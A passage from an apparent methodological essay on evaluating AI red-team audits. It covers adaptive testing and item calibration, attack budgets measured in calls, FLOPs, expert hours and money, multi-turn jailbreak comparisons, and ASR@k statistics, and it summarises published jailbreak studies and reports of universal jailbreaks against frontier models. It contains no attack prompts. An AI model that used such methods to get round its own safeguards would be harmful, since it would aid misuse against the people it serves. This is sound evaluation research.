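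The second factor multiplies the answers' probabilities together, which requires local independence. This means that, given a person's ability and the items' parameters, the answer to one item doesn't help predict the answer to another. If question 7 gives away the answer to question 8, the two answers provide less evidence than two independent answers would. According to *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures*, which discusses a simpler model with equal discriminations, violating this assumption generally biases the estimates for both people and items.

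Finally, the analyst has to know the stopping rule. A rule that depends only on recorded answers causes no more trouble for the fitted θ than the selection does, but it can badly distort a raw percentage. Suppose each probe has a 10% chance of making a target fail, and the tester stops at the first failure. Calculating the target's failure rate in each run and averaging over many runs gives about 26%. An analyst who knows the rule can instead divide total failures by total probes, which gives about 10%.

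### How selection exploits calibration errors

Even a well-run adaptive test treats its item parameters as exact, although they are only estimates. Van der Linden and Glas, in *Cross-validating item parameter estimation in adaptive testing*, group adaptive testing with other problems of choosing the best subset from many variables, where the choice tends to capitalize on estimation error. Some items will look more discriminating than they are because of chance in the calibration sample. Since the information formula squares the discrimination parameter *a*, these items' estimated information is especially inflated, so the test selects them repeatedly and reports more precision than it has.

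Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, measured the effect by comparing adaptive tests with tests of randomly drawn items, in simulations modelled on a real English grammar test. When they calibrated a bank of 788 items on 500 simulated people, more than 90% of the items that the adaptive test gave to people at some middle ability levels had an overestimated discrimination. In the random tests the share was about half, as expected by chance. Across a broad range of abilities, the adaptive tests overstated their information by about 30% with 500 people in the calibration sample and by 12 to 24% with 1,000. The largest overstatement was close to 40%, which makes the true standard error about 18% larger than the reported one. The ability estimates stayed nearly unbiased.

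Selecting items by difficulty alone almost removed the problem in these simulations, but it made the ability estimates less accurate. Starting with nearly random selection and giving information more weight as the test went on reduced the overstatement without that loss of accuracy. Van der Linden and Glas propose cross-validation, which means checking a result against data not used to choose the items.

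Auditors who choose prompts by their past success face a worse version of this problem. If an auditor tries 100 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 10%, there is a 72% chance that at least one will succeed four or more times. An auditor who keeps that prompt and reports a 40% success rate overstates the rate itself as well as its precision. The auditor can correct this by running the chosen prompt again and counting only the new responses.

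### A free-form audit under the same conditions

Nobody has calibrated the probes in a Petri audit, because the tester invents them during the conversation and no other target has seen them. An auditor could estimate the difficulty of an opening message afterwards by replaying it to many models. But the twelfth message makes sense only after the previous eleven and the target's replies to them. Replaying it to another model means including replies which that model did not write and might never have written.

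The selection condition causes less trouble than one might expect, because an AI tester that knows only its instructions and the transcript chooses each message from recorded material. The probability of an audit transcript therefore splits in the same way as that of an examination. The tester's choices would drop out of the score if the analyst knew how likely a target of any given vulnerability was to fail at each message, and calibration would supply those probabilities. A human tester can also break the selection condition. One who has spent weeks with a target and opens the official audit with tricks that worked in private is like the examiner who had seen Ben's practice papers.

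Long conversations violate local independence by design, because earlier turns are meant to change how the target responds to later ones. A target that has agreed to play an embittered employee in turn 3 is more likely to delete files in turn 9. If the results of ten turns are perfectly correlated, they amount to a single observation, and an analyst who counts them as ten will report a standard error about three times too small. Rewinding adds to the dependence because the branches share a history. Treating each whole conversation as one item would solve this, but every item would then be unique, so the auditor could not calibrate them.

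An adaptive examination also looks for items a person has an even chance of answering correctly, whereas an audit tester looks for probes that make the target fail. Against a robust target, every available probe may at first have less than an even chance of working. If all the probes discriminate equally well, the one most likely to work is then also the most informative, so both aims lead to the same choice. The choices diverge once the tester finds a probe that works more than half the time. A probe with a 95% chance of success has an information of about 0.05, a fifth of the maximum, so an examiner would drop it and an audit tester would keep using it. If the probes are calibrated, this preference for failures would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't invalidate it.

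Petri's turn limit is a known stopping rule, but the tester may also end a conversation early when it judges there is no more to gain. Nobody can write that judgement as a formula, and a tester that tends to stop early will report fewer failures. If a search finds nothing, what we can conclude depends on how strong the tester is.

Statistical models with a separate term for the tester's strength can recover some of the comparability that free-form audits lose. These models still need several testers to probe the same targets, and they don't turn improvised messages into calibrated items.

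### Adaptive benchmarks for language models

Researchers have applied computerized adaptive testing to language models, mostly to make benchmarks cheaper to run. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) calibrated six standard benchmarks by fitting the two-parameter model to the published results of 102 language models. They then tested copies of six other models saved at successive stages of training, and checked how well each score predicted the model's rank on a different benchmark of the same skill. With ten questions, the predictions were off by an average of 20.0 places when the questions were random and the scores were ordinary percentages, and by 10.1 places when the questions were chosen adaptively and the scores were ability estimates.

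Their design also separates the effect of scoring from the effect of selection. Keeping the ten questions random but scoring them with item response theory reduced the error to 14.1 places, so scoring accounted for more than half of the improvement. But with 100 questions, item response scoring of random questions barely reduced the jumps between successive copies of a model, while adaptive selection cut them by about two thirds. Adaptive selection also included fewer mislabelled questions. In a session of 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it included 0.01 on average, compared with 0.75 for random selection.

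*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used more than 3,000 language models and a three-parameter statistical model, which adds a floor for lucky guesses. Its system, ATLAS, gives at least 30 questions, then stops when the standard error is low enough or it reaches 500 questions. On HellaSwag, a benchmark where models choose the sensible continuation of a passage, ATLAS used an average of 41 of the 5,600 questions. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the full set by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions.

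ATLAS also shows that item parameters can matter when everyone answers the same questions. Two models each scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, but received ability estimates of 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher estimate did better on the harder questions, which were also more discriminating. This effect differs from the one that separates Ana and Ben, who answered different questions.

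*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,815 unpublished questions from a Chinese examination for medical undergraduates. Answers from more than 40,000 students had been used to calibrate the questions. Each model took the whole bank and a separate adaptive test. The adaptive test needed 37 questions on average, and its ability estimates had a correlation of 0.988 with the full-bank results. The average testing time per model fell from nearly seven hours to about eight minutes.

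Most of the reduction from 2,815 questions came from accepting a larger standard error. In the paper's simulations, random selection needed 89 questions to reach the precision that adaptive selection reached with 58, so adaptive selection removed only about a third of the remaining questions. The paper also reports that the adaptive test perfectly reproduced the ranking of all 38 models. This is hard to reconcile with a standard error of about 0.3, because the full results put some neighbouring models only 0.01 apart. The correlation is a safer guide to how well the method works.

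An audit judge usually gives a graded score rather than marking an answer right or wrong. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller et al., 2026) extends adaptive testing to scores anywhere between 0 and 1, including those from AI judges. The experiments covered 21 models on tasks such as summarizing and translating. The procedure ranks several models together and stops testing a pair once the evidence is strong enough to tell which is better. With 2% of the items, it reached a rank correlation of 0.75 with the full results, 0.13 higher than random sampling. Those figures exclude calibration, which takes more work than the method saves until about 70 model evaluations have been run on the same dataset.

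These four studies measure how well models perform tasks, using prewritten questions. The model answers each question separately, so its answer to one cannot influence its answer to the next. The studies show that adaptive selection from a fixed bank works for language models, but they don't validate scores from a tester that improvises in conversation.

### Could a bank of harmful requests work the same way?

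An auditor could calibrate a bank of fixed scenarios in the same way, by running them on many models and recording which models fail each one. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues propose an item response model for propensities, which is a step towards this. A simpler measure of vulnerability could use θ for the target's resistance and b for how much pressure each scenario applies.

One obstacle is that a calibration only covers the range of the models used to build it. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no calibration model answered correctly all receive the same maximum difficulty, so a fixed calibration cannot separate models that are stronger than all of those. A safety bank would have the same problem with scenarios in which no calibration model had failed. If a new target failed in several of them, the auditor would know that something was wrong but not which failures were more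 serious. Calibration also becomes less accurate for newer models. When Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error of the ability estimates at the strictest precision setting was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random split of models. A bank of harmful requests might become inaccurate faster, because developers train new models to refuse the requests that worked on old ones.

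A single θ also assumes that one trait explains most of the results. Zheng and colleagues checked this on the students' answers and found one dominant factor, more than seven times as large as the next. Resistance to misuse might not have such a factor. One model could refuse everything about weapons but help readily with fraud, another could do the reverse, and a single number would hide the difference. An auditor would need to check for a dominant factor before using the bank, and perhaps calibrate a separate scale for each kind of harm.

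A tester could also adapt its wording while keeping to the bank. *TestAgent* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) does this when testing people on mathematics, personality and mental health. A standard algorithm picks the next question from a calibrated bank, and a language model asks it in conversation. The language model then scores the reply, or asks a similar question if it can't. The paper reports more accurate results with 20% fewer questions than earlier methods.

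For an audit, this arrangement would keep the scenarios comparable while allowing the tester to respond naturally. But a reworded question may no longer have the difficulty recorded for it in the bank. That matters more for an audit than for a mathematics test, because small changes in the phrasing of a request can decide whether a model complies. The auditor would have to include the rewording in the calibration, so that b described a scenario's average difficulty across the tester's versions of it.

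### Test sets built to defeat one model

Some test sets are built adaptively and then stay fixed. For Adversarial NLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, crowdworkers tried to write examples that a particular model would get wrong, and they learned at once whether it had. They wrote against BERT-Large in the first round and the stronger RoBERTa-Large in the other two. Dynabench extended this approach into a platform for continuous data collection. Once a test set built this way is finished, every model gets the same questions, so it looks like an ordinary fixed list.

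It may still be unfair to the model that the writers were trying to defeat. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this mainly with an automatic filter. The filter trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the examples and removes the examples that the classifiers get right too easily. They applied it to four datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, and then tested all 18 on the remaining examples.

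Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of adversary. Some of this could be noise, because models with similar scores change places easily. But noise doesn't explain why models tended to rank lower on the tests filtered against them. Apart from the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, almost every model dropped several places on the test filtered against it, and none rose.

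Phang and colleagues' evidence from human-written examples supports the same conclusion, but there is less of it. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models performed at about chance, while a separately trained copy of RoBERTa-Large performed well below chance. They could examine only two adversary models there and describe their conclusions as limited.

The selection condition explains this. The adversary's answers determined which questions survived, and the final score leaves out the questions the adversary got right. If the scorer kept every question the adversary had attempted, the selection would do no harm. An audit has the same problem when the auditor searches for failures in one target, keeps only the prompts that worked, and tries them on a second target for comparison. The first target will look worse even if the two are equally vulnerable. A shared pool of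 prompts, like the one in *Inoculation Adapters*, reduces this bias as long as it draws on a search against every target.

Filtering also tended to keep examples that people disagreed about. Two of the datasets included labels from five people for each example, and the stronger the adversary, the less those people agreed about the remaining examples. Some may be truly difficult, and others ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Similarly, a tester that searches for whatever a judge will flag is likely to collect borderline cases and the judge's mistakes. An auditor should therefore have people independently label the search results before turning them into a test set.

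### Fixed list, calibrated bank or free search

For a small comparison, a fixed list is usually the best choice. A company with three candidate models and 200 known scenarios can run all 600 combinations and compare the results without calibration. Anyone with the list can repeat the test, though the list loses value if developers train their models on it.

Adaptive selection from a calibrated bank makes sense when the bank is large, each response is expensive and there are many models to test, as when a developer checks every saved copy of a model during training. For an auditor with five targets, calibration alone would take far more responses than the adaptive test could save. The bank also needs new calibration data as models improve and, like a fixed list, covers only the situations its authors included.

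Free search suits claims about possibility and reachability. If the question is whether a coding agent can delete a customer's backups and hide it, the tester should be free to try anything within the threat model. Rules that make its probes comparable would only weaken it. Free search can also support a comparison between targets, but a different kind from the one between Ana and Ben. Item response theory is meant to remove the effect of the particular questions from the score. Reachability is defined to include the tester and its choices, so two targets may receive different conversations and still be comparable, as long as the other inputs to the score stay the same. The result shows which target that tester can break more often, though a different tester might reverse the order.

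An auditor can also use these methods in sequence. The company could search freely against several of its agents, rewrite the failures it finds as scenarios with a fixed workspace and opening message, and have people check them. It could then run every agent on all the scenarios, counting only the new responses. If it builds up enough scenarios and runs enough models on them, it will have the data to calibrate an item bank. It should also keep searching, because a new agent may fail in a way that no earlier one did.

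## Setting and recording the attack budget

An auditor who lets a tester search freely has to set an attack budget, and the common units for that budget don't convert easily into one another. It took 400 conversations to make the coding agent delete a customer's backups. If those conversations averaged 20 turns, the search used about 8,000 responses from the agent. An AI tester might finish the search in a night, while a person spending an hour on each conversation would need ten working weeks.

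The auditor should record how much of the budget the tester used as well as the budget itself. If the limit is 100 calls and the tester succeeds on the third, it has used 3. If it never succeeds, it has used all 100, and we know only that this search would have needed more than 100 calls to succeed.

| Unit | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Responses the target generates | Length of the responses, and the tester's own work |
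| Turns | Exchanges in a conversation | Abandoned branches, and the many responses an agent may generate within one turn |
| Rewinds | Returns to an earlier point | How much conversation each return discards |
| Tokens | Text that the models read and write | Differences in computation and price per token |
| FLOPs | Arithmetic operations in all the models involved | Limits on access to the target, and human work |
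| Money | Total spending at stated prices | Price changes, and the risk of getting caught |
| Expert hours | People's working time | Their skill, and any software running alongside them |

Two tests with the same number of target calls can involve very different amounts of text, because a model normally rereads the whole conversation before each reply. If every message and every reply is 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), twenty separate one-turn conversations involve 8,000 tokens of reading and writing. A single 20-turn conversation involves 84,000, unless the system stores its earlier work to avoid repeating it.

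### Eleven methods under one limit

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) re-tested 11 published attack methods under the same limit on calls to the target model. Every response the target generated counted as one call, including refusals, blocked responses and anything generated while a method warmed up. A batch of ten responses counted as ten calls. The researchers logged calls to the tester's own model separately. Each search stopped at its first success or at the limit, which was 100 calls in the main comparison. The score was the share of goals reached within the limit.

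Which of two attack methods looked stronger depended on the call limit. TAP uses an AI tester to branch out from promising prompts, and Best-of-N sends random variations of the original request. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP achieved 60.5% of 200 goals at 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N, but trailed by 91.5% to 96.0% at 100 calls. Best-of-N's lead at 100 calls is less certain because it amounts to only 9 goals, compared with 34 for TAP's lead at 5 calls. The order at 100 calls also depended on the target. Best-of-N was well ahead on both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, while TAP led by 85.0% to 54.5% on GPT-4o.

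Logging the tester's calls separately showed work that a count of target calls would have missed. ReNeLLM averaged 3.9 target calls per goal, the fewest of any method with an AI tester, but it may have its tester model rewrite a prompt several times before sending it. Best-of-N averaged 42.5 target calls and made no tester calls. No method with an AI tester used the fewest calls of both kinds at every level of success. The better choice for an attacker therefore depends on whether they are limited more by access to the target or by their own computing power.

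A failed search counts as 100 calls, the limit, so these averages are informative only alongside the success rate and the limit. One method never succeeded against one of the gpt-oss models, so its average there was exactly 100. With a limit of 1,000, it might have been 1,000.

### Measuring computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary arithmetic steps that a computer performs. They estimate the cost of running text through a model as

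FLOPs ≈ 2 × N × L

where N is the number of parameters in the model and L is the number of tokens. Each step of an attack includes the cost of the target's response and of the judge that checks it. If an AI tester rewrites the prompt, the step includes the tester's computation too.

A method that uses the target's internal gradients takes far more computation per step. The version in the paper evaluates 128 candidate prompts and computes a gradient before the target generates a response. At the text lengths in the paper, this preparation takes roughly fifty times as much computation as the response. The whole step would still count as one call if the budget were measured in responses.

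The researchers ran three attack methods on ten models, with limits of up to ten responses per goal. For each limit they plotted the share of goals reached against the average computation spent per goal. They call the result a risk-compute curve. They summarize each curve with one number, "compute to 50% risk", which is the average computation per goal at the lowest limit that lets the attack reach at least half of the goals.

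Two targets can look almost equally vulnerable by success rate but take different amounts of computation to attack. A simple template attack reached 99% of goals on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 94% on the 7-billion-parameter version. Reaching 50% risk took 8.2 TFLOPs (trillion operations) on the small model and 22.8 on the large one, 2.8 times as much.

Part of that increase comes from the target's size rather than its resistance. A target with more parameters uses more compute per response, so attacking it takes more compute even if the attack succeeds after the same number of tries. Comparing models of the same size removes this effect when testing whether safety training worked. Ehghaghi and colleagues do this with Qwen3-4B and a version with additional safety training. Under the template attack, the additional training lowered the final success rate from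 86% to 83% and slightly raised the compute to 50% risk, from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. Under an attack in which an AI tester refined its prompts, the original model was more robust at low budgets and the safety-trained one at higher budgets.

The absolute totals are less reliable than these comparisons. The paper's judge has 8 billion parameters and reportedly reads about 2,000 tokens at a time, so by the formula a single check would take about 32 TFLOPs. That is nearly four times the total reported for reaching 50% risk on the smallest Qwen2.5 model. The judge may have read much less text than the paper states.

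### Calls or computation

He and colleagues object to using computation as the main budget for three reasons. Outsiders can't calculate the FLOPs of a closed model because they don't know its size, but they can count its responses. Every attack on a closed model has to call it, but some use no tester model or gradients. And attackers often run out of access to the target, since providers limit how fast a customer can send requests and may suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious ones. Two attacks with equal FLOPs can differ greatly in how often they risk detection.

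Ehghaghi and colleagues reply, in effect, that calls are a poor measure of effort because one call can take orders of magnitude more computation than another. FLOPs do not depend on the hardware, they measure the work of the target, tester and judge on one scale, and anyone who knows the equipment and prices can convert them to time, energy or money. Ehghaghi and colleagues also cite the practice in computer security of rating a system by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. A defender who can't stop an attack might still make it require too much computation to be worthwhile.

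Much of the disagreement comes from having different attackers in mind. He and colleagues consider only attackers who send text to a model and read its replies, and for such attackers the number of calls is the natural limit. Someone who has downloaded a model can call it as often as they like without anyone noticing, so computation is a better measure of their attack budget. An auditor can log both calls and computation. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolkit for this kind of testing, logs them automatically, along with elapsed time. For a closed target, the auditor would log the tester's FLOPs and leave the target's FLOPs blank.

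The work-factor argument depends on the extra computation being large enough to deter an attacker. A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would complete 22.8 TFLOPs in about a quarter of a second, so an attacker would hardly notice the difference between 8.2 and 22.8 TFLOPs.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, give a case where the extra computation an attack needs could mislead an auditor. They attacked Llama 2 7B behind two filters that reject unnatural-looking text. The attack reached 62% of goals with either filter in place, but one filter made it take about 4.5 times as much computation. The researchers regard that filter as giving a false sense of security. An evaluator with a small budget would have stopped before the attack succeeded and credited the filter with more protection.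 On the same imaginary processor, the median attack would take about 39 minutes with that filter and 9 with the other. An auditor testing hundreds of goals might well stop a run at 20 minutes, but a determined attacker with one goal would not.

### Work done before the run

A tester may start a run with prompts that somebody has already spent weeks perfecting. Boreiko and colleagues note that an attack using a look-up table of ready-made prompts would count as zero FLOPs. Some of the attacks they compare rely partly on such prompts, so their FLOP counts leave out the work of finding them. They think this omission matters little in practice because developers will probably fix the weaknesses that well-known prompts exploit. It still matters to an auditor comparing two testers if only one of them started with prompts from earlier work.

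Hand-written templates did very well in He and colleagues' comparison. One template reached 62% of goals on Llama 3.1 8B with a single call and stayed ahead of Best-of-N for the first ten calls. But, as the paper acknowledges, neither the target calls nor the tester calls include the human effort of writing the template. When a method learns its strategies by practising on the target during the test, every practice call counts toward its budget. Measured by calls, the template therefore looks efficient partly because its author did the learning before the test.

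A fairer account separates the cost of preparation, F, from the cost of each goal, v:

total cost for n goals = F + n × v

If a template takes 40 hours to write and one minute to apply to each goal, an attacker with 200 goals needs 13 minutes per goal, while an attacker with one goal needs just over 40 hours. If the template is already public, F is zero for the next attacker, and the auditor should say so. *AdversariaLLM* makes a related distinction between the resources used to find a prompt and those used to sample responses to it. Best-of-N uses few resources to find a prompt and many to sample responses, while gradient-based attacks do the reverse.

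F should include failed versions of the attack. Boreiko and colleagues tried several ways of adapting each attack to their filter and reported only the best, which is reasonable for finding out how strong the attack can be. But the reported computation is then what an attacker would use if they already knew which version was best. Work on earlier targets is harder to quantify. A team that has spent months on a developer's previous model will apply what it learned to the next one, so the auditor should at least describe that experience.

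### Conversations, branches and rewinds

A 20-turn conversation in which the tester rewinds five times could count as one attempt or many. Suppose each rewind discards three of the target's replies. The finished conversation contains 20 replies and the discarded branches contain 15, so the tester has used 35 target calls. The tester has also followed six branches, including the final one, and each could have produced a failure.

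Whether a test with rewinds counts as one attempt depends on which attacker the tester is imitating. A person who reaches a model through a programming interface chooses what conversation history to send with each request, so they can rewind at will. For that attacker, the whole tree of branches can reasonably count as one attempt, although the provider may see 35 requests. If a deployed agent deletes files at a customer's request, editing the conversation can't undo the deletion. An audit of that agent should forbid rewinds past such actions or count each new branch as a separate attempt.

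The auditor should publish the number of conversations, the turns in each, the rewinds, the replies each rewind discarded and the total target calls, so that readers who prefer a different counting rule can apply it. If the conversation above and a single prompt each counted as one attempt, the conversation would get 35 times as many target calls.

Comparisons between conversations and single prompts often involve unequal budgets. *MT-JailBench* (2026) warns that one multi-turn method may score higher than another simply because it has a larger search budget. *M2S* (2025) reports that people conducting multi-turn attacks succeeded on more than 70% of the goals in a standard benchmark, where automated single-turn attacks on strong defences had success rates below 10%. But the human attacks took a great deal of labour and time. *MultiBreak* (2026) also found higher success rates for conversations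 than for single prompts with the same harmful intents. It allowed one attempt of each kind, but each conversation ran from two to six turns and so used more calls.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 35% for single-turn attacks and 86% over five turns. If the 35% came from one try per goal and every goal had the same chance of success, five fresh tries would succeed on 1 − 0.65⁵, or 88%, of goals without any conversation. Real goals vary in difficulty, so repeated tries would probably do worse. In the extreme case, where 35% of goals always succeed and the rest never do, repetition would add nothing. Only a test with five single-turn tries per goal could show how much of the gap comes from conversation.

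*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes closer to this control. It counts a conversation of up to five turns as one attempt and adjusts the single-turn methods to use roughly as many target calls. One of those methods gets five calls and lets its tester learn from each reply, but the target never sees the earlier exchanges. That is the main remaining difference from the multi-turn conversations, although the methods also write their prompts differently.

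Some evidence suggests that conversation has an effect of its own. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found that the same content could produce different outcomes depending on whether it was sent in one turn or several, and that protection against one format did not guarantee protection against the other. So five turns are not equivalent to five retries, although matching the number of calls does make a comparison fairer.

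### How the target affects the effort

The same tester, under the same rules, can spend more effort on one target than on another. In *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026), an adaptive tester attempted 30 tasks per target. It averaged 19.7 turns on Claude Haiku 4.5, with a maximum of 38. On five models with downloadable weights, the averages ranged from 3.9 to 4.7, and no conversation lasted more than nine turns. Haiku also ran inside a different agent program from the others, so the gap may not be due to the model alone.

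A limit of nine turns would not have shortened any conversation with the five downloadable models. It would have cut off at least 12 of the 30 conversations with Haiku, because they averaged 19.7 turns and none ran longer than 38. Haiku might then have looked much safer than it does with a longer limit. That result would be correct for an attacker who gives up after nine turns, but it would be wrong to apply it to a more persistent one.

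Removing the limit creates the opposite problem. If a tester keeps going until it succeeds, its success rate will approach 100% on every target it can eventually break, and those targets will differ only in how much effort they took. An auditor should report the success rate together with the distribution of effort. The average alone can mislead, since a mean of 20 turns could come from conversations that all ran about that long or from a mixture of very short and very long ones.

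Effort also varies with the goal. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach 50% risk differed by a factor of about five between categories of harm on the safety-trained Qwen3 model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the UK AI Security Institute's red team, reports that getting round one model's safeguards took about five hours for a narrow category of biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harms. The speaker attributes this difference, which an average over both categories would hide, to companies' investment in protecting against a particular subset of requests.

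### Expert hours and money

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses expert time as a measure of how strong a model's safeguards are. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. A government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the same improvement as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round the safeguards that works across many requests. These hours are mostly F in the formula above, because each further request takes little extra effort once the jailbreak exists.

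In 2026, AISI's red team took about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The reported times for the model's successor, GPT-5.6, are less precise. According to Penligent, a security company that cites OpenAI's documentation, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some of them within hours.

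Hours are easy to understand and reflect human ingenuity that a count of calls leaves out, but they don't show how much automation the experts used. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the same red team, after another model refused a request, used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. An hour of that work is very different from an hour of typing prompts by hand. A record of expert time should therefore include the software used, the number of calls to the target and the number of people, since six hours for a team of five may mean 30 hours of work. It should also describe the experts' experience, although skill is different from effort.

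The number of hours needed to break a model also depends on chance. Suppose two models are equally hard to break, and at every moment a search has the same small chance of succeeding. If a team searches each model once, one search will take at least ten times as long as the other in 18% of comparisons, and at least 40 times as long in 5%. A 40-fold difference between two single searches would therefore be fairly good evidence of a real improvement, but a threefold difference would be very weak evidence. Using several independent teams, or several goals that need different jailbreaks, would give a steadier estimate.

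A budget stated in money can combine staff time, computing and access fees in one total. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to pay to reliably break four leading models' safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. Breaking the safeguards cost under $300 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. For those two models, the figure is a lower bound on the cost of these attacks, and the actual cost could be slightly or much higher.

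The $14,000 figure is also not a lower bound for every attacker. If a specialist charges $300 an hour, ten hours of work cost $3,000. AISI's discovery of jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours suggests that hiring a skilled person might sometimes cost less. The two results are consistent, because AISI tested the model before launch and OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI reported. But they show why a dollar cost needs a description of what the money bought. It also needs a date, since the price of computing changes.

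Forkast reports that OpenAI devoted more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, to automated searches for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. This programme-wide total indicates how much the company invested, but without the number of goals and the results over time, we can't tell how much effort a typical jailbreak took.

### Plotting a curve and choosing its range

Most of the problems above are easier to see when an auditor reports the success rate at every budget up to the limit. This need not require more testing than reporting it at a single budget. If the auditor logs each target call and the judge's verdict on it, one run of 100 calls per goal gives the success rate at every budget from 1 to 100 calls. The auditor can use the same log to plot separate curves of success against calls, tokens and money.

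Testers that plan ahead are an exception. A tester told it has 100 calls may use the first 20 to explore, whereas one with a limit of 20 would start attacking immediately. Results from the first 20 calls of the longer run would then understate what the tester could do with a limit of 20. An auditor who needs an accurate figure for a small budget should run the tester again with that limit.

The threat model should set the range of the curve. If the company with the coding agent suspends accounts after 20 suspicious requests, the curve should cover 1 to 20 calls for an attacker with one account. If the company thinks a serious attacker could open 100 accounts, the curve should extend to 2,000 calls. Budgets spaced by ratio, such as 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, show the early part of the curve clearly without a long axis. When 2,000 calls per goal would cost too much, the auditor can run the full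 budget on a random sample of goals and a smaller one on the rest.

The auditor should choose the range of budgets, and any single budget to highlight, before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who favoured TAP could report the result at 5 calls, and someone who favoured Best-of-N could report the one at 100. Where two curves cross, the auditor should report the range of budgets over which each method is stronger.

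A curve that is still rising at the largest budget doesn't show where it will level off. A flat curve may only show that the tester has run out of new attacks. A method with eight fixed templates can't improve after eight calls, however vulnerable the target is. Ehghaghi and colleagues saw a similar plateau when they optimized prompts on a small model and used them against a larger one. Success rose quickly, then levelled off at about 15% of goals. They attribute the ceiling to the quality of the prompts as well as the robustness of the target. A different tester might have kept finding failures at budgets where this one had stopped improving.

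## Counting successes over repeated attempts

A tester's success rate usually rises with the number of attempts, even if the tester learns nothing from them. Most models choose their words partly at random, so a target that nearly always refuses a request may occasionally comply. Suppose that every attempt at a goal has the same probability p of success and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

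ASR@k for one goal = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1%, this is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500.

### Why the average success rate is not enough

For a set of goals, ASR@k is the average of these probabilities, so calculating it requires each goal's own p. The two targets in the earlier example have the same 1% failure rate. With 100 attempts per goal, the first target, which might fail at any goal, has an ASR of 63%, while the second, which always fails at the same few goals, has an ASR of only 1%.

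An auditor who put the average p into the formula would predict 63% for both targets. That is the highest value possible with an average of 1%, because any variation in p between goals lowers ASR@k. Variation can also reverse a ranking. If the second target always complied with 5% of the requests, its ASR would be five times the first target's on a single attempt, but the first target would have the higher ASR from six attempts onwards.

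Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this effect in data on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the probability of never succeeding fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. For most models, the average success rate over all requests approached 100% much more slowly, because a few requests were very hard. The average rose faster for Llama 3 8B, which had no such group of hard requests, since every request succeeded against it within the allowed number of attempts.

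An auditor who has stored M attempts at a goal, c of them successful, can calculate ASR@k for any k up to M:

ASR@k = 1 − C(M − c, k) / C(M, k)

C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from M, so the fraction is the share of choices that contain no success. With two successes in 100 stored attempts, ASR@10 is 19%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) warns that this number describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts really differ. Sending the same prompt 100 times to a target that always gives the same reply amounts to one attempt. But setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero doesn't guarantee identical replies. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) repeated ordinary prompts at temperature zero and found that replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

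### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Estimating the chance of success over more attempts than were stored requires some assumption about the goals. A simple shortcut is to use each goal's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, but this is unreliable for hard goals. If the true p is 0.3%, there is a 74% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. The shortcut would then give a zero chance of success for any number of attempts, although 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of reaching the goal.

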